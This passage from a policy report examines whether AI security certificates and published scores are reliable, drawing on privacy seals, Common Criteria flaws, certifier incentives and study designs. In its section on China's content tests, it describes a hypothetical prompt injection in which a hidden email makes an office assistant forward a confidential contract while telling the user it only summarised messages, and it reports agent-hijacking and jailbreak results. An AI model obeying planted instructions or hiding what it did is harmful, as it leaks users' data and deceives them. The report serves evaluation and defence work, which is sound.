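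BBBOnLine, a competing scheme that examined applicants in more detail, may have done better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, or about 1%, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. With so few certified sites, the difference could be due to chance. The stricter review also limited how many sites the scheme could certify. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates in total and later closed to new applicants.

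These percentages don't apply to AI because they describe privacy seals, not security certificates. The same mechanism could affect AI certification if a developer with weak defences can earn a certificate cheaply and gains more from it than a well-known competitor would.

### Certified chips with serious flaws

Governments use Common Criteria, an international standard, to evaluate products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory examines the product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. Evaluations often take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If money and expertise were enough to make certificates reliable, Common Criteria certificates would be among the most reliable.

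In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library that the chipmaker Infineon used to generate encryption keys. The library took a shortcut that made it much easier to work out a private key from its public key, which should be practically impossible. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified to a high Common Criteria level, according to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, the university research group that helped find it. Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017) reported that the flaw affected 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

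EUCLEAK, disclosed in 2024, was another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software. An attacker with physical access to a device could take measurements that revealed its secret key. The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest certification levels. The heise online article *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security office apparently had the flaw and needed recertification with updated software.

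If the 80 evaluations had been independent and each had even a 10% chance of finding the flaw, all of them would have missed it only about 0.02% of the time. Either the flaw was extremely hard to find, or the evaluators shared a blind spot. AI certifiers would also risk sharing a blind spot if they relied on a common set of attacks or reused each other's results for a widely used model.

### What thousands of certificates show

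*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examines certified products in general rather than only famous failures. The researchers built software that compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities, and found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the software could link only 13% of certificates to a product in the database, and makers of smartcards rarely report flaws there.

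About 59% of the matched vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were public beforehand, but many may not have been present in the certified product, because the software treated version 5.1.2 of a product as vulnerable if the database listed version 5.1, even though the later release might have fixed the flaw.

The result most favorable to certification is that products that had met stricter requirements tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. For six of the nine requirements that Janovsky and colleagues examined, including those on testing and vulnerability analysis, the rank correlation with severity was between −0.24 and −0.35. Stricter requirements were almost unrelated to the number of vulnerabilities, with all correlations weaker than 0.1.

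A correlation of −0.35 means that the strictness of a requirement accounts for about 12% of the variation in how products rank by severity. Some of this relationship may be due to selection, because companies that seek demanding certificates may already build better products, and simple devices may reach high levels more easily than operating systems do. The study also had no uncertified products for comparison. It is still the best evidence from these older schemes that stricter certificates go with better security, and it suggests that the level of a certificate matters more than having one.

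Certificates also leave public records that can help people respond to a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues used references between certificates to trace the ROCA flaw from two products named in an early warning to the chips inside them, and then to more than 100 other certificates. But the search missed Estonia's identity cards, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. An AI certificate that listed the underlying model and its main components could make such searches more reliable.

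### What an evaluator leaves out

A certificate can be accurate and still mislead a customer. Patel (2026), drawing on experience as a Common Criteria evaluator, explains in *SoK* that a certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, judged against a list of claims that the seller wrote. The seller also decides which parts of the product to include in the evaluation.

The maker of an office email assistant could seek a certificate that excludes the function that displays links and images, which the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot relied on. The certificate would be correct, but most customers would assume that it covered the whole assistant.

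Customers can also misunderstand the security testing. Patel explains that many evaluations require only a search for publicly known vulnerabilities and some attacks based on the results. The evaluators assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, but criminals don't have these limits. Researchers once defeated a certified device for entering card PINs with a small hole and a paperclip. According to Patel, the attack was so cheap that nobody had thought to test for it.

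When a seller updates a certified product, the certificate doesn't cover the new version. A customer then has to choose between installing a security update and keeping the certified version with its known flaw. Sellers can extend a certificate to cover minor updates, but this takes time. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such extensions for products with known vulnerabilities. One covered an update that fixed three flaws made public before the original certification three years earlier. In several, a flaw was dismissed because it was outside the evaluated part of the product.

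This problem is likely to be worse for AI. If a developer updates its assistant every two weeks, a yearly certificate based on a single test covers the current version for two weeks out of 52. Updates can also weaken a model's defences, as happened with Claude. A certifier could test every important update, but the certificate would then become a continuing service and cost much more.

Patel's account comes from one evaluator in one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and does not measure how common each problem is. But it is consistent with the data from Janovsky and colleagues, which show that flaws often lie outside what the certificate covers or are discovered after it is issued.

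### Who pays the certifier

In most of these schemes, the company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the certifier. AI developers also usually hire the bodies that certify them to ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier that fails too many applicants risks losing business to a more lenient competitor.

Suppose 100 companies seek a certificate that costs $5,000 if they pass, and 40 of them have insecure products. A strict certifier that fails all 40 earns $300,000, while a lenient one that passes everyone earns $500,000. If customers can't tell the two certificates apart, even the 60 companies with secure products have reason to choose the lenient certifier, because it is quicker and asks fewer questions. The strict certifier could lose most of its business as a result.

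TRUSTe's record fits this account. Edelman notes that the company charged up to $7,999 a year and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (2015) later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 per skipped check, and accepted new reporting duties.

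Certifiers probably face the most pressure to be lenient where they have the most discretion. A laboratory has little room for leniency on a test with a fixed procedure and result. But Patel observes that no rule can specify how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth of a vulnerability analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Adaptive red teaming of AI systems leaves the same room for leniency. A customer can't easily tell whether a red team found nothing because the product was secure or because the team stopped early.

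Supervision can make certifiers stricter. In the payment-card experiment, the approved scanners left between 7 and 18 flaws, while the two unapproved ones left 20 and 25. This is consistent with supervision working, but Rahaman and colleagues caution that six services are too few to show that approval made the difference. Even approved scanners broke the council's rules, so the council would also need to check certifiers' work after approving them.

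Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they negligently approve a bad product, or requiring them to publish complaints about the companies they certify. Insurers already have some incentive to want accurate certificates, since they lose money when a careless company passes. The insurer behind Cyber Essentials has this incentive, although its loss on each policy is capped at £25,000. An AI insurer that could lose much more would have a stronger reason to demand serious testing.

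### A content test and a hijacked assistant

China has gone further than most countries in setting numerical pass marks for generative AI. In 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a set of basic security requirements for services offered to the public. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Both documents use "security" broadly, and much of the testing concerns whether a system produces content that the authorities consider harmful or illegal.

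TC260-003 set three main pass marks for a system's answers:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the system should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the system should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

These rules have an advantage over a certificate that checks only a company's procedures, because a system can fail them. The third test also stops a developer from passing by making the system refuse everything. But a system that answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions still passes, and an attacker needs only one answer. Developers may also run the tests themselves with question banks they built, which gives them an even stronger incentive to be lenient than a paid certifier.

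A system could pass all three tests and remain easy to hijack. Suppose an AI office assistant reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward a confidential contract to a stranger. It forwards the contract and tells the user, "I have summarised your messages." That reply would pass a test for illegal or offensive content, because the harm lies in forwarding the contract. Testers would need something like AgentDojo, which checks whether an agent carries out planted instructions, to catch the attack.

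CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek included such tests. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

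The evaluation does not show that a product that met China's standard was insecure, because CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on its own servers, whereas the standard applies to a public service, including any filters the company adds. CAISI is also an American government body that was comparing a Chinese company with American ones, so independent replication would be valuable. A fair test of the standard would run both the content questions and the hijacking attacks on the same services, then check whether the services with the best content scores were also the hardest to hijack.

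## Whether certificates and published scores earn justified public trust

The damage from an inaccurate certificate depends on how people respond to it, for example whether they let an AI office assistant read confidential files that they would otherwise have kept from it.

Trust here means relying on a system, and it is justified when people rely on the system only as far as its security warrants. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, distinguish overtrust, in which people rely on a system too much, from undertrust, in which they avoid a system that would serve them well. A label that raises trust in every system reduces undertrust but makes overtrust worse.

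Suppose 1,000 employees use AI assistants, and half of the assistants are well defended and half are poorly defended. An employee who shares files with a well-defended assistant saves £10 worth of time, and one who shares files with a poorly defended assistant loses £20 on average.

| | Employees who share files with a well-defended assistant | Employees who share files with a poorly defended assistant | Total gain or loss |
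|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 40% | 40% | −£2,000 |
| Label on every assistant | 60% | 60% | −£3,000 |
| Label only on well-defended assistants | 60% | 20% | +£1,000 |

Labelling every assistant increases trust by half and leaves employees worse off. If attacks did less harm, the extra sharing could benefit employees on average, but those with poorly defended assistants would still be worse off. A good label therefore widens the gap between how much people rely on strong systems and on weak ones.

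### Experiments that measured only trust

Most experiments on AI labels can't show whether that gap widens, because the participants judged imaginary systems that were neither good nor bad.

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in AI before and after learning that it had earned a label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations. Every participant saw the label, so part of the rise could come from answering the same question twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Some of the 12 people interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

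In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) showed a label only to participants chosen at random. In one experiment, 232 people recruited through social media and direct messages read about a fictional system that screens job applications. A simple label raised their trust in the system's competence by about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale. A label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.6 points. The list contained no test results, so people trusted the system more without learning how well it had performed.

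The effect was much smaller, about 0.8 points, when the team showed the longer label to 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population. In that experiment, people who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. This helps customers if unlabelled systems tend to be less secure, but it hurts a small developer that has a secure product and can't afford certification. This drop in trust may be smaller in ordinary use, because the experimenters told participants that the second system had no certificate, which sellers rarely do.

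Other experiments found almost no effect on trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust unchanged, although participants who trusted the issuing institution trusted the AI more. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through a financial adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified their automated adviser, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. Neither group trusted the adviser noticeably more than people given no assurance. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed trust far more than either assurance did.

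Tausch and colleagues mention that such mixed results may arise because a label helps only when people already doubt the system. That can't be the whole explanation, because De Almeida and colleagues found about the same effect for music recommendations as for job applications, although participants had more confidence in the music system. The issuer's credibility and how fully the experimenters explained the label may also matter.

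### Experiments in which quality varied

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for often using general trust ratings that are not tied to evidence of how well a system performs. At least two recent experiments avoided this by giving people AI systems of different quality.

In the first experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that certification raised average trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and slightly reduced vigilance. Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre that took part in the work, concludes that certificates lead people to expect more than the certificates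 can guarantee.

Certification also had a benefit in this experiment, making people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when it was correct. But lower vigilance could make it harder for people to reject bad advice.

People may be slower to correct excessive trust in an AI system's security than in its accuracy. A user can notice that an AI system keeps misidentifying bacteria, but an assistant that would obey a malicious email works normally until someone sends one. Even then, the user may not notice, as in the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Months of trouble-free use could therefore strengthen the unjustified trust that a certificate created.

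The second experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), tested published scores in a simulated market based on Akerlof's argument about used cars. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many systems were poor and how much information participants could see about the systems.

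Participants who had no information about the systems' quality used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. Others saw each system's accuracy score but not its data quality, which determined how well it would handle new cases. This partial information helped them avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

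A separate group saw both measures in a market full of poor systems. This full information kept them from trusting the poor systems, but they still trusted good ones too little. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and so earned about 20% less than they could have.

This is the best evidence here that a published score can produce justified trust, but the experiment was designed so that the score was informative. Security scores from fixed attacks may not be informative because, like the accuracy score in the experiment, they can look good without showing how a system handles new cases. The participants also faced ordinary errors, not an attacker looking for the system's weak points.

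### Why people's stated preferences are weak evidence

People are much more enthusiastic about certification when asked about it directly in surveys. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, 81% said they would rather use an AI system with a label, and 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept its decisions. Tausch and colleagues found that certification made almost no difference in their own experiment, but they cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser.

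Part of the reason is that respondents give up nothing by saying yes. The question also draws attention to the label, whereas a real buyer compares prices and features and may never notice the label. Respondents may also imagine a better label than the one they will get. Only 55% of participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study agreed that the label they saw addressed their concerns about AI. In Wischnewski and colleagues' study, participants most wanted seals based on formal verification, which was also the kind they understood least.

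Even if we could accurately predict people's behaviour, we would learn whether assurance increases trust, but not whether that trust is justified. For example, sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it, but many people would presumably have said that the seal reassured them.

### A government test that the public cannot see

The US government has created a testing framework for the most capable AI models but has not published it. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer, who can refuse, for up to 30 days' access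 before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, describe the measures in it or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the public because much of the published evidence about American models' safeguards comes from the UK government's AISI.

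*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, not how well it resists them. A model that is bad at hacking could still forward a confidential contract because a stranger emailed it instructions to do so. Customers who hear that the government has tested a model may not know the difference, and could trust the model too much even if the tests are excellent.

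Evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends withholding dangerous test questions and attack methods, and holding back a large share of any test set so that developers can't train on it. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also aim just below a published threshold.

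These reasons justify hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the whole framework. ISED's default is to disclose as much as possible. When evaluators can't release a dataset, it advises them to explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps to publish invented examples. CAISI similarly published its agent-hijacking results with success rates and an outline of the method.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* compares the framework with government reviews of drugs and vehicles. Those reviews involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. People who can't judge a drug trial themselves are protected because others may challenge it, a protection they don't have when a test is classified.

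The framework is mainly meant to warn agencies about dangerous capabilities and give defenders early access, and it can do both in secret. The public has no basis for trusting a model more because it has been tested under the framework, though the secrecy is not evidence that the tests are poor.

### Separating the standard-setter from the verifier

Secrecy makes it more important that someone other than the test's designer can catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's test underestimated a model's abilities, nobody outside the agency could notice.

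The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use. The extra step would take time and money, though the Federation considers both manageable.

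It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A company could then see why it had or hadn't received early access to a model, without learning anything about the classified tests.

The proposed assessors would be independent of developers but not of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could catch technical errors but might hesitate to embarrass a sponsor. The public would also have to take the result on faith unless the assessors published at least a summary of the assessment's scope and their level of confidence, as the graded audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues would require.

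### What a published score should disclose

ISED asks evaluators to disclose a test's purpose, its method, the exact system tested, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The table applies this advice to an invented test of an office email assistant.

| What to disclose | Example | Mistake it helps readers avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether a stranger's email can make the assistant leak files | Treating the score as a measure of security in general |
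| Method | Testers tried 1,000 scenarios and revised each attack up to 50 times; software checked whether a planted file had left the mailbox | Comparing the result with a test that allowed one try |
| System tested | Version 4.2, with its filters on, in October 2026 | Applying the result to a later version |
| Result and uncertainty | The attack succeeded in 30 scenarios, so the rate for similar scenarios is probably between 2% and 4% | Treating a tiny difference between products as real |
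| Limits | Testers did not hide instructions in images or attachments | Assuming that the assistant resists attacks nobody tried |
| Conflicts of interest | The assistant's maker chose and paid the testers | Assuming that the testers had no reason to be lenient |

Uncertainty is the easiest of these to overlook. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87 may be no better.

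Few customers will read all six rows. ISED suggests matching the amount of detail to the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get more sensitive information, and developers would get the full findings they need for repairs. Erlei and colleagues likewise recommend prioritizing information people can act on over completeness.

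The short version for most customers should state a result plainly. A grade such as MLCommons' "Good" can mislead if its name suggests more than it measures. A list of principles is worse because it can raise trust without reporting any result.

A better summary of the invented test would read, "Persistent attackers made this version leak a file in about 3 of every 100 scenarios." A company that expected 50 such attackers a year could then plan for one or two leaks and keep its most sensitive files out of the assistant's reach. The summary should also name the tester and the funder, and give the date or update after which the result no longer applies.

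## What evidence would show that a standard reduces vulnerabilities

To find out whether a standard made a product more secure, researchers have to estimate how secure it would have been without the standard. They need a reliable measure of security and a fair comparison, and both are hard to get.

### Outcome measures and how each can mislead

The number of reported vulnerabilities is easy to collect, but it rises when people look harder. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers found that AI was changing how fast people discover flaws, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as vulnerable. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list grew from two or three a week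 to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most of the recent ones were correct. A standard that took effect in January 2026 would have appeared to double the number of vulnerabilities. A standard that makes companies accept outside reports would also raise the count, even if it led to more repairs.

A better main outcome is the success rate of new attacks, which testers withhold from developers until they have finished measuring. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models can have different weaknesses even when their training is the same. An old jailbreak may therefore stop working only because the developer retrained the model, even if the model has as many weaknesses as before. Testers need to write new attacks for each version, using the same methods and amount of effort.

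They also need to measure their grader's errors separately for each group they compare. In the same paper, about 60% of the grader's "vulnerable" verdicts on one collection of jailbreaks were correct for the first set of models. For a second set, about 48% were correct, though this figure is imprecise.

FAR.AI's measure, the cost to find a jailbreak, reflects an attacker's effort but also depends on prices. If a developer doubled its price per request, the cost of breaking its model would roughly double with no change in the safeguards, so researchers should also report the number of attempts. The measure also can't rank two models when testers find no jailbreak in either, because a result of "at least $14,000" for both doesn't show which is harder to break.

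Measuring effort in testers' hours avoids the problem of prices, but the hours are hard to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a red-teaming programme that estimated hours from short intervals in which a tester sent at least one query. The researchers set the interval length to match what testers reported in a survey, but warn that people may overstate their hours.

A company's repair times can look misleadingly short if it blocks one wording of an attack and marks the flaw as fixed, or if the average leaves out flaws that are still open. For example, a company that repairs nine flaws in one day each and never repairs a tenth has an average repair time of one day if the average leaves out the tenth. Researchers should count a flaw as fixed only when new variants of the attack fail, and should include unrepaired flaws in the results.

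Confirmed incidents are the measure closest to what the public cares about, but their number also depends on how many attackers are interested and how many victims notice. Organisations that adopt a standard may notice more. In Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), users of the scheme rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held a certificate. A standard that improved logging could also appear to cause incidents, because better logs would reveal ones that previously went unseen.

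Insurance claims are useful evidence because insurers have usually checked them, but they cover only insured losses. As with Cyber Essentials, differences between policies can also be mistaken for differences in security.

### Estimating the weaknesses nobody found

Biologists can estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain how the same idea applies to defects. Two teams search the same product separately. If the first finds n₁ weaknesses, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

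N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Say the first team found 40 weaknesses and the second found 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of the other weaknesses, its 30 are 30% of the total, so about 100 exist. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves about 42 unfound.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same weaknesses. Imagine that the product really has 100 weaknesses, 40 easy to find and 60 hard:

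| | Easy, of 40 | Hard, of 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team finds | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Second team finds | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Expected number found by both | 16.8 | 1.2 | 18 |

The formula now gives 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67 weaknesses. The teams have found 52, so they would conclude that about 15 remain, when 48 do. The overlap is large because both teams found most of the easy weaknesses, and it is little help in estimating the number of hard ones.

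Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA software professionals had inspected. The researchers knew how many defects each document contained. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend using at least four inspectors and a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

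AI red teams may be even more alike than human inspectors, because many use the same tools. Bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", according to new Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The results of four teams that run the same attacking program are therefore closer to one independent test than to four.

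The estimate is more reliable when the teams use different methods. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlap to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. A version of the method that added a different kind of evidence, a record of the changes the agent had made, succeeded in 269 of the 277. Theodoro warns that the estimate can fail without any sign in its output. For an office email assistant, researchers could combine an automated attacker, human red teamers and engineers who read the application's code.

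The teams must also agree on what counts as the same weakness. If they treat two wordings of one prompt injection as separate weaknesses, they may record 6 matches instead of 12, which doubles the estimated total to 200. Treating different weaknesses as the same lowers the estimate. Researchers should set the matching rule before they see the lists, and every team should test the same version of the product.

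Another check is to plant known flaws, as in the payment-card experiment. A team that finds 20 of 25 planted flaws and 40 real ones has found about 80% of the real flaws, if the two kinds are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection that planted flaws are usually much easier to find, which would again make the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

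| Design | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after adoption | Lasting differences between companies | Anything else that changed over the same period |
| Early adopters compared with later adopters | Changes that affect both groups equally | Early adopters may have been about to improve anyway |
| Random order of adoption | Companies' choice of when to adopt | Volunteers may differ from other companies, and knowledge may spread between groups |
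| Random choice of which test results developers see | Differences between developers and between products | Repairs may spread to the hidden results, and the study doesn't test the effect of certificates or customers |

A before-and-after study compares each product with its own earlier version. If new attacks succeeded 30% of the time before adoption and 18% afterwards, the standard might have helped. But the developer might also have switched to a better model, or adopted the standard just after a bad incident that would have led to repairs anyway. Stronger attackers could also make a useful standard look ineffective.

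The second design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change that would probably have happened without the standard. Suppose that over the same year, the attack success rate falls from 30% to 18% among adopters and from 32% to 25% among companies that adopt a year later. The adopters improved by 12 percentage points and the others by 7, so the estimated effect is 5 points. Later adopters make a better comparison than companies that never adopt, because they were also willing to adopt the standard.

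The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the standard. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but a company may adopt the standard because it has just hired a security team, and that team may speed up improvement regardless of the standard. Later adopters may also start preparing before they adopt, which would make the standard's effect look too small.

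If 200 companies want to adopt a standard and assessors can handle 100 a year, a lottery could decide who goes first, so that companies don't choose their own timing. A large software company could more easily do the same with its own products, but its product teams probably share security staff. The study will underestimate the standard's effect if those staff apply what they learn to products still waiting, and overestimate it if they neglect the waiting products to prepare the others for assessment.

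In the last design, testers attack every product in the same way but show its developers only a random selection of the results. Suppose each kind of attack at first succeeds 40% of the time. After the developers have made repairs, the testers find:

| Attacks used in the second test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The exact attacks shown to developers | 5% |
| Fresh attacks of the kinds shown | 25% |
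| Fresh attacks of the kinds not shown | 35% |

The score on the original attacks improved by 35 points. But on new attacks, developers improved only 10 points more against the kinds they had seen than against the kinds they had not. This comparison would be direct evidence on whether a test leads developers to fix weaknesses or only to improve the score.

FAR.AI could run such a study with little extra work, since Timm and colleagues already send transcripts of successful attacks to the affected developers. They could randomly choose which attack techniques to disclose first. Withholding a dangerous flaw from the people who could fix it would be wrong, so testers would have to report serious flaws immediately and delay the rest only briefly. The results might then not apply to the most serious flaws.

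None of these designs fully accounts for attackers who switch to products that haven't adopted the standard. For example, suppose 1,000 products adopt a standard and 1,000 don't, and each group would have 100 incidents a year without it. The standard stops 40 attacks on the adopters, but 20 of those attackers then succeed against the other group. Adopters now have 60 incidents and non-adopters 120, so the standard seems to halve the risk, but total incidents have fallen by only 10%, from 200 to 180.

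Researchers could measure whether attackers move to companies that haven't adopted the standard by varying the share of adopters across industries. They might randomly choose some industries in which 20% of companies adopt first and others in which 80% do. If non-adopters suffer more incidents in the 80% industries, attackers are probably moving to them. Attackers can also switch to weaknesses that the standard doesn't cover, so researchers should count all incidents, not only the kinds that the standard tests for.

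### How many products a trial needs

Incidents are rare enough to make trials large. Suppose that 10% of products have an incident each year and researchers want to detect a fall to 6%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of products needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94] / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720.

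The first bracket depends on the chosen error rates, the second on the random variation in incidents, and the denominator on the size of the effect. If incidents fell from 10% to 6%, a trial with only 100 products in each group would miss the fall more than 80% of the time. If incidents were ten times rarer, falling from 1% to 0.6%, each group would need about 7,800 products.

There are too few frontier developers to test a standard reliably by randomly assigning some of them to follow it. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers four leading developers. If a lottery assigned two of them to a standard and those two then had the most secure models, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. Sending each model 10,000 attacks would measure its security more precisely, but the study would still include only four developers. For frontier models, researchers can learn more by randomly choosing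 which attacks each developer sees.

There are enough applications for a trial, but many run on the same few models and share those models' weaknesses. If each group of 20 applications shares a model, and the correlation between incidents within a group is 0.05, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many applications, or about 1,400 instead of 720.

A trial can be much smaller if it measures how often new attacks succeed instead of counting incidents. Suppose the average success rate is 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across products, and the standard reduces the average to 24%. About 100 independent products in each group would be enough to detect that reduction. Researchers would still have to show that products with lower success rates have fewer incidents.

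### What car crash tests can teach

That link between scores and harm has not been established for AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how systems behave in the real world.

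Car researchers have linked crash-test ratings to deaths. *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined cars with side airbags. It found that drivers of cars rated "good" for side impacts were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". The analysis allowed for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, but careful drivers may prefer well-rated cars, which could explain part of the difference.

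Crash tests vary in how well they predict deaths. IIHS's *About our tests* gives a 46% lower risk of death for cars rated good in an older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. The figure is 12% for the newer small overlap test, which tests the front corner on the driver's side. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first concerns head-on crashes between similar vehicles and the second covers all frontal crashes. The 12% figure probably understates how well the newer test predicts deaths in the crashes it imitates.

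A test's underlying measurements can be more useful than its grade. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers' risk of death was 30% lower for every 10 centimetres less that the car's side pillar moved inwards. Most measurements predicted deaths even though at least three-quarters of the vehicles were within the "good" range. AI testers should therefore publish attack success rates as well as grades such as MLCommons' "Good", so that researchers can later compare the rates with incidents.

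An AI version of this research would track security incidents over several years in products with published scores. It would need to control for the number of users, the sensitivity of their data and how attractive they are to criminals. Otherwise, good security could appear to cause attacks, because a bank's well-defended assistant might have more incidents than a florist's weak one.

The small overlap test also shows that good results on a test may not carry over to conditions it doesn't cover. Between the test's introduction in 2012 and 2016, 13 carmakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one did well enough for a good rating, three for acceptable, two for marginal and one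 for poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the passenger side caved in 13 inches further than the driver's side had.

IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver. The improvements were real, given the lower death rate. But someone who judged the whole car by its rating would have overestimated how well it protected the passenger.

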